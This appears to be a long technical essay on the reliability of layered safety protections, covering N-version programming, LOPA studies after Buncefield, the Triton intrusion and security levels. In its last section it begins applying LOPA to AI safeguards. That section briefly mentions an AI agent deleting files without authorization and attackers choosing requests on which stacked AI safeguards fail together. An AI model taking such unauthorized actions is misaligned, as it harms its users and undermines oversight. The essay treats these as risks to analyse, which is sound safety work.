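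About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson attribute these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics, not to the specification.

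Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had followed no proper development method, that 200 acceptance cases were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow real diversity. They contrasted the experiment with a UCLA study of six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

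Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. Their students had also done their own testing before the 200 test cases. The programming problems in both studies were tiny by industrial standards, and UCLA's longer specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for diversity. Knight and Leveson also objected to counting identical faults, because faults in apparently unrelated parts of their own programs had caused failures on the same input. The UCLA study had not tested whether failures were independent.

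Knight and Leveson's best evidence was a NASA-led repetition, in which four universities used a method close to UCLA's to produce 20 programs, which were run on 921,000 inputs. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* analysed the results and, Knight and Leveson report, also rejected independence. One of their critics took part in that analysis. The repeated finding makes it hard to blame the original result on careless students. Avizienis may still have been right that a stricter process reduces shared errors, but Knight and Leveson knew of no controlled experiment that had compared stricter and less strict processes.

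Voting among three versions still made failures about 17 times rarer in the experiment. A single version failed on about 0.0007 of cases on average, and groups of three failed on about 0.00004. If failures had been independent, groups of three would have failed on about 0.000001. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one program and advised against using the technique in crucial systems if the reliability analysis assumed independence.

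Few people could afford to repeat such work, because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Large language models have since made programs much cheaper to write, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again.

### Making the layers deliberately different

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all the teams draw on the same population of programmers and methods, so they find the same demands difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the teams have to work differently, for instance with different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, θA(x) and θB(x), and:

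P(both fail) = μA × μB + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if demands that are difficult for one method tend to be difficult for the other, and negative if they tend to be easier for the other. If it is negative, the probability of joint failure is lower than the product of the two failure probabilities.

Suppose each method still fails with probability 0.9 on 1 percent of demands and 0.001 on the rest, but no demand is difficult for both. When a demand is difficult for A, B fails with probability only 0.001, and vice versa. Both methods then fail together on about 0.00002 of demands, a fifth of the 0.0001 that multiplication gives.

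This advantage disappears quickly if the difficult demands overlap. If one in a hundred of A's difficult demands is also difficult for B, the two layers fail together as often as independent layers would. If one in ten is, they fail together on about 0.0008 of demands, eight times the independent figure.

Littlewood extended the result to hardware. Two manufacturers might test their components under different stresses, so that each eliminates weaknesses the other leaves in. He thought negative covariance was unlikely in practice. But if two methods are equally good on their own, using one layer from each is on average at least as reliable as using two from the same method. Diversity is therefore a good reason to prefer a design, but it does not justify multiplying the PFDs, because nobody knows the covariance in advance.

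### What an analyst can do about dependence

The simplest remedy is to give one of the layers no credit. Suppose the tank's alarm layer has a PFD of 0.1 and its trip has a PFD of 0.01, but both close the same valve, which fails on 0.5% of demands. An analyst who credits only the trip uses 0.01.

A more exact method is to credit the shared part once. Without the valve, the alarm and operator fail on about 0.095 of demands, and the trip's sensor and logic fail on about 0.005. The tank overflows if the valve fails, or if the valve works but both of the other parts fail:

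0.005 + 0.995 × 0.095 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0055

Multiplying the two full PFDs gives 0.001, which understates the risk by more than a factor of five. Crediting only one layer overstates it by less than a factor of two. The exact calculation therefore gains little when the layers share one valve, and installing a second valve would benefit the plant more.

Chambers and Pearson note that IEC 61511 may allow a shared part if it is much less likely to fail than the rest of the layers. The valve should be compared with the probability that everything else in both layers fails at once, which is 0.095 × 0.005, or about 0.0005. The valve is less likely to fail than the alarm layer, which fails one time in ten, but it is about ten times as likely to fail as everything else in both layers together. Chambers and Pearson add that such an exception is hard to prove, especially once the analyst allows for design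 and maintenance errors.

The calculation for the valve is already a small fault tree. A larger tree can include several shared causes of failure, such as a power supply or a technician who tests both sensors, as long as each appears once and connects to every layer it can disable. The tree can include only causes the analyst has thought of, and each needs a probability, so it does not solve the problem of unknown difficult demands.

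An analyst can address those by measuring how often B fails on the demands that A missed. This gives the conditional probability directly, whatever the cause of the dependence. A few such demands are enough to reveal strong dependence. In the example with difficult demands, B would fail on about eight of the first ten demands that A missed, whereas an independent layer with a PFD of 0.01 would probably fail on none.

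Confirming that two layers are nearly independent takes much longer. To show with 95 percent confidence that B fails on no more than 1 percent of the demands A misses, testers need to see B handle about 300 of those misses without a single failure. If A has a PFD of 0.01, it takes about 30,000 demands to produce 300 misses. The petrol tank's trip faces 0.12 demands a year, so the test would take 250,000 years.

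Testing with simulated demands is faster, but they have to resemble the real ones. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that a program's measured reliability applies only to the mix of demands in the test. They also say that the requirement for airliner control systems is usually interpreted as a failure probability of one in a billion per hour, or about one failure in 114,000 years of operation. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at such low failure probabilities.

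Software that handles thousands of requests a day can produce enough misses to test for independence, provided the claimed failure rates are not extremely low. A developer of AI safeguards could use those misses to check whether two models make correlated errors, but the result might not hold if an attacker later chose a very different mix of requests.

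## What regulators found in real studies after Buncefield

On the evening of 10 December 2005, the Buncefield fuel depot in Hemel Hempstead, near London, began taking a pipeline delivery of petrol into Tank 912. A gauge displayed the tank's level on a screen in the control room. At 3:05 the next morning the gauge stuck. The screen showed a steady level while the tank kept filling, and at 5:37 petrol began to run out of the vents in the roof.

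The air was still, so the vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and members of the public noticed it and warned the staff. At 6:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which also started a firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. By then more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and lasted five days.

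Nobody died at Buncefield, but the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account of the causes, notes that the effects on people might have been worse at a busier time. It was early on a Sunday, and the industrial estate next door was quiet. Courts later convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

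### Which protections failed

| Protection | Why it did not stop the overflow |
|---|---|
| Supervisor watching the level | The stuck gauge showed a steady level, on a display hidden behind those of other tanks |
| Three high-level alarms | All three took their readings from the stuck gauge |
| Independent high-level switch, meant to close the inlet valves | The padlock that should have held its test lever in the working position was missing |
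| Emergency stop button on the screen | It had never been connected to anything |

A LOPA team would have given the three alarms no credit against a stuck gauge, so only the switch would have counted. The depot had fitted a new switch in July 2004. To test it, a technician raised a lever, which set off the alarm circuit as a full tank would. Lowering the lever disabled the switch, because the manufacturer had designed the lower position for tanks that needed a low-level alarm. A padlock was supposed to keep the lever horizontal between tests. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, so they did not fit it.

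The formula λτ/2 does not fit this kind of failure because it assumes that a device is as good as new after each test. At Buncefield a test could leave the switch disabled, and testing more often would have created more opportunities for the same mistake.

The gauge was also far less reliable than LOPA teams usually assume. It stuck 14 times between 31 August and 11 December, about once a week, while the usual figure for a control loop is one failure in ten years. Many of these incidents were harmless because supervisors noticed the fault and freed the gauge by raising it and letting it settle again. But the contractor never found the cause. Howard (2013) points out in *The Buncefield Incident* that the gauge appeared to work each time the engineer left, and that nobody seems to have considered replacing its mechanism.

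The gauge and the switch had different jobs, but the same contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, had supplied and installed the switch and maintained the gauge. The depot had no effective way of recording faults in either. The COMAH Competent Authority explains that the gauge was unreliable and the switch disabled, so each fault made the depot depend more on the other device. Managers did not examine the two faults together. Another petrol tank at the site had run for at least nine months without a working high-level switch, so the switch's PFD during that time was 1, regardless of any value calculated from its failure rate.

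The supervisors had little chance of compensating for the faulty equipment. An operator elsewhere controlled the pipeline filling Tank 912, and the supervisors could not see its flow rate. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. An alarm that gave 20 minutes' warning at the lower rate would have given only 12 at the higher one. Some supervisors worked up to 84 hours in seven days, and they routinely relied on the alarms to tell them when to act. The alarms were therefore part of normal control, although a worksheet might have listed them as a separate safeguard against mistakes.

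### Why depots had to submit LOPA studies

The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) called for an agreed way to determine the SIL of overfill protection. Depots were already using several inconsistent methods. The board wanted the common method to account for nearby people and sensitive places, how intensively the depot operated, how closely operators monitored the tanks, and how reliable the tank gauges really were. A joint group of industry and regulators then suggested LOPA.

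The board also recommended that tanks holding petrol and other highly flammable liquids have an automatic overfill prevention system, physically and electrically separate from the gauge. It described automatic protection as a starting point that did not override the risk assessment. A depot doing a LOPA therefore already knew roughly what the regulators hoped to see, and used the calculation mainly to decide how reliable the system should be.

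### Fifteen answers to much the same question

HSE asked its Health and Safety Laboratory to check a sample of the studies depots had submitted. The review, published in 2009, covers 15 studies and examines seven in detail, which it calls companies A to G. All 15 dealt with overfilling a tank of flammable liquid, usually petrol. In 11, the existing protection was an alarm from the tank gauge and a second alarm set at a higher level, each with an operator to respond. The other four had an automatic trip instead of the second alarm.

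The appendices list the values behind each study. They vary enormously.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events a year, added together | 0.000235 | 11.8 |
| Conditional modifiers, multiplied together | 0.00039 | 0.0675 |
| PFDs of existing layers, multiplied together | 0.001 | 0.19 |

The range for conditional modifiers covers 14 studies, because the row for the remaining one contains an impossible probability of 10.

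Part of the variation is real. Company A's ethanol tanks, which received 14 deliveries a year, had the lowest initiating frequency. Company B's petrol tank, which received 192, had the highest. The number of deliveries accounts for a factor of about 14, but the two frequencies differ by a factor of 50,000. Company A's figures imply one initiating event in about 60,000 deliveries, and company B's imply one in 16.

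Company A reached its low total by splitting each event into several errors and multiplying their probabilities. For an overflow caused by excess fuel on the ship, it multiplied the 14 deliveries by 0.001 for a ship carrying more than its papers stated, 0.001 for an outside inspector missing the excess, and 0.1 for the operator failing to notice during the transfer. This gave 0.0000014 a year, or once in about 700,000 years. The reviewers doubted that the errors were independent, and they suspected that the company had counted the operator's monitoring again later as a protection layer.

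After applying the conditional modifiers, company A calculated a frequency of 0.0000002 fatal accidents a year, against a limit of 0.000001. By this estimate, the tanks met the limit without any protection layers. This result should have prompted the analysts to check their figures, but they concluded that the existing alarms were sufficient.

Company B's total, by contrast, may be too high. Its analysts used HEART, the method for estimating human error, and found that operators would miscalculate the free space in the tank on 48 deliveries in 1,000, or nine times a year. The reviewers thought the individual HEART estimates were reasonable but that the company might have been too cautious overall. Eight of the 15 studies gave a combined frequency for all initiating events of less than 0.01 a year, so company B's total was unusual.

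### Shared equipment and double counting

Many of the 15 studies failed to show that their protection layers were independent. In company B's study, the gauge alarm and the supposedly independent switch used the same logic controller. At company E, one operator apparently had to respond to both alarms, so HSE's reviewers would have credited only one of them. Company G counted failure of the tank gauging system as an initiating event and then took credit for that system's alarm, even though the alarm could fail along with the gauging system, as Tank 912's alarms had.

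Other studies counted the same fact twice. Company A used a probability of 0.1 that someone would be near the fire and another 0.1 that the fire would kill them. It justified the second figure by the small number of people on site, which the first figure already accounted for. If a person near the fire would almost certainly die, the true risk was about ten times the figure in the worksheet.

Company G multiplied its risk by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures. Neither factor is a conditional modifier, and together they cut the calculated risk tenfold.

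Company B estimated a 0.019 probability that nobody would detect an overflow in time, partly by taking credit for two gas detectors that it did not have but might install. Its only existing means of detection was an operator who walked round every two hours. Since an overflow had to be found within 30 minutes, the operator would miss three out of four, a probability of 0.75. The reviewers also objected that detection was a protection against harm and did not belong among the conditional modifiers. Replacing 0.019 with 0.75 raises the product of company B's modifiers from 0.00039, the lowest in the table, to about 0.016. Much of the variation between studies therefore came from how the analysts treated the evidence, and little from the tanks themselves.

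### Where the numbers came from

The most common problem across all 15 studies was that analysts used values from tables in the British edition of IEC 61511 without enough justification. This mattered most for human error, which depends heavily on local conditions. The tables give only suggested ranges, but analysts often copied a figure from them and added a brief explanation.

Some sources were plainly unsuitable. Company B took several error probabilities from a worked example that the post-Buncefield task group had invented to demonstrate LOPA. It also used the failure rate of a radar gauge for a mechanical float switch. Company E took its ignition probability of 0.08 from a study of blow-outs on offshore platforms, although a large cloud drifting across land will probably reach an ignition source.

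The studies also contained simple slips. Company F entered a valve's PFD of 0.011 as if it were a yearly frequency. The valve had to close about 122 times a year, so it would have failed about 1.3 times a year. Company E said it tested a level sensor yearly but calculated the PFD for a monthly test, which made the sensor look 12 times as reliable.

A sensitivity analysis would have shown which of these values mattered, but only one of the 15 studies included one, and it varied a single input. Company D's calculation, for example, gave a required RRF of 13, which is SIL 1. It assumed a 0.1 probability that someone would be in the affected area. HSE's reviewers considered this too low, because the damage at Buncefield suggested counting everyone within 250 to 300 metres of the tank. With a probability of 1, which company B used, the required RRF would be about 130, or SIL 2.

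Detailed analysis could provide a useful check, though it did not guarantee a better answer. Company B built a fault tree for its gauge alarm and the supervisor's response and got a PFD of 0.079, nearly all of it from the supervisor failing to act. The company could not use this figure because IEC 61511 did not allow a claim below 0.1 for such a system, but the reviewers noted that the result supported the standard's limit.

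### Why the recommendations were better than the calculations

Eleven of the 15 studies recommended a new or upgraded overfill trip built to a SIL, usually one that closed the inlet valve automatically. HSE's reviewers approved of this, given the problems they had found. In the summary table, 11 studies have a target of SIL 2, but only two of their calculated gaps fall in the SIL 2 band. Eight fall below it, and one falls in the SIL 3 band. The main text gives different gaps for a few studies, and with those figures four match the target instead of two.

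Company D's calculation required an RRF of 13, but its consultant recommended a trip with an RRF of 200. The reviewers thought the consultant was probably allowing for uncertain data and for the duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, and they found the recommendation reasonable.

When the reviewers replaced company B's doubtful modifiers and PFDs with values they found more realistic, the required RRF rose from about 380 (SIL 2) to 8,000 (SIL 3). They still settled on "at least" SIL 2, because they also suspected that the initiating frequencies were too high. Like the consultants, they in the end relied on judgement about how much protection a petrol tank should have.

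This makes the sound recommendations weak evidence that LOPA works. If most consultants recommended SIL 2 whatever their worksheets showed, they may have chosen it because regulators already wanted automatic trips. The analysis may still have helped by making companies describe their protections in enough detail for someone else to find the shared controller or the missing detectors.

The reviewers saw only documents, took them at face value and did not visit the sites, so they warned that some of their comments could be wrong. A study that looked careless might have described a well-run depot. HSE chose the sample, and the fuels, delivery methods and numbers of transfers differed, so the spread in the appendices does not measure how much analysts would disagree about one tank. However, the reviewers could identify the problems with arithmetic and double counting from the documents, and those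 problems could change the required SIL on their own.

### What changed after new guidance

In December 2009 regulators and industry published detailed guidance on LOPA for fuel tanks, which took account of the laboratory's findings. They then asked the 50 British sites with relevant tanks for new studies. Chambers and Pearson described the first results in 2011.

When Chambers first saw such studies in 2006, most relied on an engineer's statement and a single source as evidence, and few analysts tried to show that the data suited their site. By 2011 companies were supplying more evidence, though its quality still varied between studies and even within one. Where analysts applied HEART correctly, the resulting error probabilities looked reasonable.

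Many of the old mistakes remained. Some analysts counted a gauge's alarm as protection against failure of the same gauge. Others counted low staffing twice, or used the offshore ignition data. Some applied HEART without adjusting for the conditions that make errors more likely, so their figures were too low. One study multiplied the error probabilities of two operators who checked the same tank. One engineer said he did not know where the error probabilities in his company's risk assessment came from, only that the company had always used them.

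Chambers and Pearson also found that some studies left out major initiating events already known from experience. Others assumed too small a danger area. Under the guidance, which is based on the damage at Buncefield, people are considered at risk up to 250 metres from the tank if they are outdoors, and up to 400 metres if they are in buildings not designed to resist a blast. With those distances, some sites had to consider societal risk as well as the risk to individuals.

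Every site had listed who took part in its study, but none included a human factors specialist, although operator error was central to most of the scenarios. Chambers and Pearson recommended consulting such a specialist wherever operators did safety-critical work, and having someone uninvolved in the study review it before submission.

The 2011 paper does not give the number of studies that contained each mistake, so it cannot show how much the guidance helped. Chambers was also the lead author of the 2009 review, so the two reviews probably applied similar standards, but the second is not an independent check on the first. Still, the same errors recurred, which suggests that written rules were not enough for analysts without experience in numerical risk assessment.

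### Would two teams agree?

The Buncefield reviews could not settle this because no two teams analysed the same tank. A proper test would compare the SILs that several teams chose from identical information, ideally alongside a full quantitative risk assessment.

The Finnish research centre VTT ran an exercise of this kind, described in *From risks to requirements*. Analysts used two machinery standards to set requirements for a mobile work machine and a robot cell. They worked on nine cases for each and produced 299 risk estimates with both methods. VTT considered it debatable whether either method gave the right answers, and concluded that each industry would at least have to calibrate its method to its own level of risk. Neither standard uses LOPA, so the experiment shows how one could test LOPA but not how well it would perform.

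LOPA teams can disagree before they calculate anything, because they take their scenarios from hazard studies that may differ. *PHAs at Identical Plants*, a 2019 conference paper, compared hazard studies of two processes, each run at several sites. A given hazard was as likely to appear in only one site's study as in all of them. Two LOPA teams could therefore do every later step correctly and still protect their plants against different accidents.

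Even for the same scenario, the inputs are rough. The consultancy Process Improvement Institute estimates that a typical LOPA factor could be ten times too high or too low, so a PFD of 0.01 could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1. It attributes nearly all the variation to how well people maintain, design and buy the equipment. If three such factors were all ten times too low, the calculated risk would be 1,000 times too low, an error of three SILs. Independent errors would partly cancel, but a poorly managed site is likely to have several factors wrong in the same direction, as Buncefield did.

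Bridges and colleagues still count more consistent decisions among LOPA's benefits, but they offer no comparison between teams to support this. King, who has examined case studies of LOPA in use, says the method's apparent simplicity gives a false sense of security and that even practitioners do not recognise the problems. The laboratory's reviewers also called LOPA's ease of use deceptive, because an analyst needs to know both the plant and numerical safety methods.

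### Whether SILs themselves invite misuse

Engineers also disagree about what a SIL means, so better LOPA studies would not remove every difficulty. Redmill's *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* compares three safety standards and argues that standards derive SILs in different ways and that none explains the concept satisfactorily. As a result, purchasers ask for SILs, and suppliers apply them inconsistently or where they do not belong.

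The 2009 review describes a consultant who specified SIL 2 when the calculation required an RRF of 2. The consultant may have been treating the level as a general grade of quality. This practice can be defended, because a SIL also sets standards for design, testing and management, and a company with poor data may want stricter ones. But a reader can then no longer tell from the level how much risk reduction the plant needs.

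Later writers have tended to repeat Redmill's complaint. iESM's *Application Note 9*, part of a handbook on engineering safety management, is meant to help engineers avoid misusing safety integrity and recognise when others misuse it. Ladkin (2025) objected to an assessment that described an operating system as suitable up to SIL 3, in a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers titled *Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-based OS to SIL 3 /ASIL D*. He wrote that people often mistake SILs for levels of criticality.

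According to another message in the same discussion, a program inherits a numerical requirement from the SIL of the safety function it carries out. But assessors do not check whether the program meets this requirement, because doing so is largely impractical.

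## Deliberate attack on protection layers

Engineers developed LOPA for accidents like the Buncefield tank overflow, so its numbers are based on equipment wearing out and people making mistakes. An attacker who wants to cause an overflow can choose when to act and which protections to disable first, which affects every term in the calculation.

### How an attack changes each term

The petrol tank's gauge can be estimated to stick 0.1 times a year because similar gauges fail at a fairly steady rate. Attacks depend on people's decisions, so their rate can rise suddenly, for instance when a weakness in a common controller becomes known. Twenty years without an attack at a depot would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that attacks happen less often than about once in seven years, and even that assumes a constant rate, which there is no reason to expect.

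An attack also changes the conditional modifiers. The tank's calculation assumed that someone is nearby a fifth of the time. An attacker who waits for a busy shift raises that probability to 1, which makes a death five times as likely.

An attacker can also pick the demands a layer handles worst. The two programs with shared difficult demands would then fail together with probability 0.81 per demand instead of 0.0081. The same problem arises when people try to misuse AI systems. Proof tests also give less assurance, because an attacker can disable a trip the day after technicians test it.

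Deliberate attack most affects the step where the method multiplies failure probabilities. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) describes an attacker who suppresses a dam's alarms while sending its controller a falsely low water-level reading. The controller keeps the gates closed, the operator hears no alarm, and the reservoir rises. The dam's ordinary hazard study already lists both failures, but as separate accidents, whereas the attacker causes both at the moment when they do the most damage.

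Suppose that once in 10,000 years a single intrusion freezes the petrol tank's level display during a delivery, silences the alarm and disables the trip. With modifiers of 0.1, it would cause 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001 fatal fires a year, which is the company's entire limit. A more reliable valve or a second sensor would not reduce this figure, because the intruder disables the trip whatever its SIL. No one could show from experience that such intrusions are that rare.

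In *Established Standards Help Secure the Functional Safety Lifecycle*, Bassett (2025) points out that an attack can also cause several hazards at once, with consequences that the original hazard study did not identify. A separate LOPA for each scenario would miss the combination.

### The Triton intrusion

In 2017 attackers went through a company's computer networks to install malicious software, now known as Triton, on the safety controllers of its petrochemical plant in the Middle East. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), this gave them complete remote control of the system meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. The FBI describes the attack as the first designed to allow physical damage and deaths if a plant ran in an unsafe condition.

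The software had bugs. In August, several controllers detected an anomaly and automatically put the plant into a safe state, and investigators then found the intruders. The plant had also shut down in June, but an article reposted by InfoSec News reports that this shutdown was mistaken for a mechanical fault. An analyst who checked the plant's records in July would therefore have found an ordinary equipment problem and a safety system that seemed to work.

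The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment of a programmer at a Russian defence research institute. Prosecutors allege that he and others designed Triton to let the plant run unsafely while everything looked normal. They also allege that the group tried and failed in 2018 to break into the computers of an American company with similar refineries. No court has tested these claims.

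Nobody was hurt. An accident would also have required a dangerous condition in the plant, caused by an ordinary fault or by the attackers. The case shows that an intruder can take over a safety system, but a single intrusion gives no useful estimate of how often this happens. The automatic shutdown is also weak evidence that the next attack would fail. The FBI reports that the attackers came back after August to collect information on how the plant had responded.

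### Adding attacks to the calculation

Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, keep the LOPA calculation and add probabilities of successful attack. In their model a safety system can fail because its hardware fails or because an attacker has disabled it. The attacker can reach it directly, with probability a. Alternatively, the attacker can take over the BPCS, with probability c, and then get from there into the safety system, with probability b. The probability that an attack disables the safety system is:

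s = a + cb − acb

If the hardware has a PFD of p, the whole safety system fails with probability p + s − ps. The last term avoids counting an attack twice if both routes succeed.

The two systems no longer fail independently, because an attacker who controls one may gain control of the other. After allowing for this, Tantawy and colleagues obtain a limit on the hardware's PFD. With T for the tolerable frequency, it can be written as:

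required PFD = (T − F₁a − F₂b(1 − a)) ÷ ((1 − a)(F₃ − F₂b))

The three F terms are accident frequencies, which the analyst works out from the causes and the existing layers:

- F₁ is the frequency if direct attacks on the safety system always succeeded.
- F₂ is the frequency if the safety hardware never failed, but every attacker who took over the BPCS also disabled the safety system.
- F₃ is the frequency with no safety function at all, including the effect of attacks on the BPCS.

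The top line is the part of the tolerable frequency that remains for hardware failures after attacks have used the rest.

Their example is a chemical reactor that can overflow and kill two or more people, simulated at Qatar University with a real control system. The tolerable frequency is 0.000001 a year. Ordinary LOPA requires an RRF of 113. From security tests and a public database of known weaknesses, they put the probability of a successful attack on the BPCS at 0.033. Dividing the formula by T then gives:

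required PFD = (1 − 148.68a − 7.6b(1 − a)) ÷ ((1 − a)(117 − 7.6b))

The table applies this to several pairs of values. The third and fourth rows are from the paper's own example.

| Direct attack succeeds (a) | Attack spreads from the BPCS (b) | Required RRF, approximate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 117 |
| 0.003 | 0 | 210 |
| 0.003 | 0.0426 | 500 |
| 0.004 | 0.03 | 650 |
| 0.004 | 0.0426 | 1,400 |
| 0.005 | 0.0426 | No value is enough |

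Even a perfectly secure safety system needs an RRF of 117 instead of 113, because attacks on the BPCS create extra demands on it. In the third row, direct attacks account for 45 percent of the tolerable frequency and attacks through the BPCS account for 32 percent. This leaves only 23 percent for hardware failures, so the required RRF rises to 500.

The best argument for this method is that it shows when better hardware cannot solve the problem. If a is above about 0.0067, direct attacks alone exceed the tolerable frequency, and the company has to improve security or find another kind of protection. The formula also shows where to start, because a small reduction in a is worth about 20 times as much as the same reduction in b. Cutting the data link between the two systems would reduce b to zero and more than halve the RRF required in the third row.

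Its main weakness is that nobody can measure the attack probabilities accurately enough. Raising a from 0.003 to 0.005 turns a requirement within SIL 2 into one that no equipment can meet. Tantawy and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute such probabilities and have no agreed data for them. They suggest estimating insider attacks from the number of employees with access, but consider an accurate rate for outsiders impossible. They propose a sensitivity analysis instead, but in this example it would mostly show that the analyst knows too little to set the requirement.

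The formula may also understate the risk from attacks that start the accident themselves. The paper assumes 0.01 attacks a year, which it defines as attacks that make the BPCS fail, and multiplies this frequency by the probability that the BPCS and the safety system both fail, about 0.003 in the third row. But the BPCS has already failed in these attacks, so the analyst needs the conditional probability that the safety system fails too, which is about 0.07 with the paper's inputs. These attacks would then use about 70 percent of the tolerable frequency instead of 3 percent, and the design in the third row would exceed the limit by about two thirds.

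### Security levels

Most plants handle attacks under a separate set of standards, IEC 62443, which covers the security of industrial control systems. A company divides its equipment into zones, each with common security requirements, and identifies the connections between zones, called conduits. It then sets a target security level for each zone and conduit. The standards define these levels by the kind of attacker (Braband, 2016, *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*).

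| Security level | Protection against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple methods, few resources, general skills and little motivation |
| 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources and motivation, by people who know industrial control systems |
| 4 | The same kind of attack with extensive resources and high motivation |

A zone can have different security levels for different needs. For example, an overflow trip needs strong protection against altered commands, but keeping its level readings secret matters less.

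Security levels and SILs both run from 1 to 4, but they measure different things. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017) finds no simple match between them. Of the 41 requirements for security level 1, railway safety standards directly cover more than half, and ordinary good practice usually meets about another quarter. Safety engineers usually do not address the rest, so a high SIL does not guarantee even basic security.

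A 2015 draft of one part of IEC 62443 calculated security levels much as LOPA calculates an RRF. Its example scored likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiplied the scores and divided the result by a tolerable score of 4. Braband objected that the scores are only rankings. A "major" impact scored 4 is not known to be twice as bad as a "minor" one scored 2, so the ratio has no clear meaning. The draft also did not justify the tolerable score or explain how a ratio of risks could identify a type of attacker. Braband preferred to assess each threat qualitatively and strengthen the relevant requirements until every risk was acceptable.

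### Protections without a digital connection

A plant can also install safeguards that an attacker cannot reach through a network. In *Managing the Cybersecurity Threat to Hazardous Process Plants*, Marszal describes a review that identifies where they are needed. The analyst takes each scenario from the hazard study and asks whether someone who controlled the plant's computers could cause the initiating event and disable every safeguard. If at least one safeguard is out of the attacker's reach, such as a relief valve or a mechanical overspeed trip, the scenario needs no security level. If the attacker could disable them all, the team sets a security level based on the severity of the consequence or adds a safeguard that does not depend on a computer.

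Marszal's example is a reactor that needs cold hydrogen to control its temperature. An intruder could close the hydrogen valve, hide the alarms and disable the automatic trip. For an accident that kills one person, Marszal assigns security level 2, which the plant can reach with familiar measures. For a toxic cloud that kills several people outside the site, he assigns level 4, which most plants could reach only with difficult and expensive changes.

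A relief valve would not stop this reaction, and a stronger vessel would not help because the temperature has no upper limit. The team therefore adds an analogue copy of the trip. A second temperature sensor sends a current to a simple relay, which closes the shut-off valve by cutting its power. The copy uses no software, so changing the digital trip's program would not affect it. But it relies on the same valve, so it would not help if that valve seized.

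The main advantage of this approach is that the team does not need to know how often attacks happen or how likely they are to succeed. It can start from the existing hazard study and test a relief valve or relay in the usual way.

But a yes-or-no test does not show whether one remaining safeguard is enough. Suppose intruders disable all the petrol tank's digital protections once every ten years, and a hard-wired trip with a PFD of 0.01 remains. With modifiers of 0.1, there would be 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 fatal fires a year, ten times the limit. Marszal's review would still require nothing more. The hard-wired trip also needs the same maintenance as any other layer.

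Similarly, a LOPA analyst cannot convert a security level such as level 2 into a PFD, because it does not specify what fraction of attacks will fail. Setting the level by the number of people an accident would kill is also questionable, because the attacker's skill does not depend on that number. If the American account of Triton is right, a state research institute attacked the plant, and such an attacker fits level 4 even when the accident would kill only one person.

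### Guidance in 2025 and 2026

Current guidance brings the two kinds of work closer together but replaces neither. IEC 61511 requires a security risk assessment of the safety system, as Control Global notes. A 2024 technical report from the International Society of Automation (ISA) adds security work at each stage of a safety system's life. Bassett wrote in October 2025 that the second part of the ISA report was still under development.

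Gas Processing News' *Update to ISA/IEC 62443 Standards addresses organization-wide cybersecurity* (2025) describes a revised standard for a company's whole security programme. The programme must reduce risks to tolerable levels, but each company may choose its own methods. IEC (2025) issued guidance on plants with internet-connected equipment, which includes assessing the effects on safety functions.

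In Britain, HSE published its own guidance for inspectors, known as OG86, in 2017. Capula's *Transitioning from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (2026), a vendor's white paper, reports that HSE chose IEC 62443 as its new benchmark from 1 April 2026 for top-tier COMAH sites that need enhanced security. HSE inspectors Evans and Buttrick presented the change at a conference in October 2025, in *Moving from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443*.

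Capula argues that companies should now treat an attack as an initiating event and give the BPCS no credit against it, and sometimes give the safety system none either. For the petrol tank, this would add a worksheet row with a factor of 1 for the alarm and for any trip the attacker could reach. The row would still need an attack frequency, which nobody can measure. In that row, the depot could use test records to support a PFD only for a device with no digital connection.

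## Putting numbers on AI safeguards

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to stop an AI system from causing or enabling harm. Examples include refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, and classifiers, smaller models that screen requests or answers. Developers place several safeguards in sequence, as plants do with their protections. A fuel depot may go decades without an attack, but the developer of a popular AI model receives malicious requests every day and can count at least some of them.

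OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September 2026, describes two main ways the model could cause serious harm by hacking. A malicious person could use it to attack an important computer system, or the model could take a harmful action that nobody authorized. An analyst could set up either case as a LOPA scenario.

### The terms in two cases

In the table below, the person asks a chatbot for help making a weapon. The agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer, and it deletes files its user wanted to keep.

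| LOPA term | Person seeking dangerous help | Agent taking an unauthorized action |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | A dangerous request | The agent begins to delete the files |
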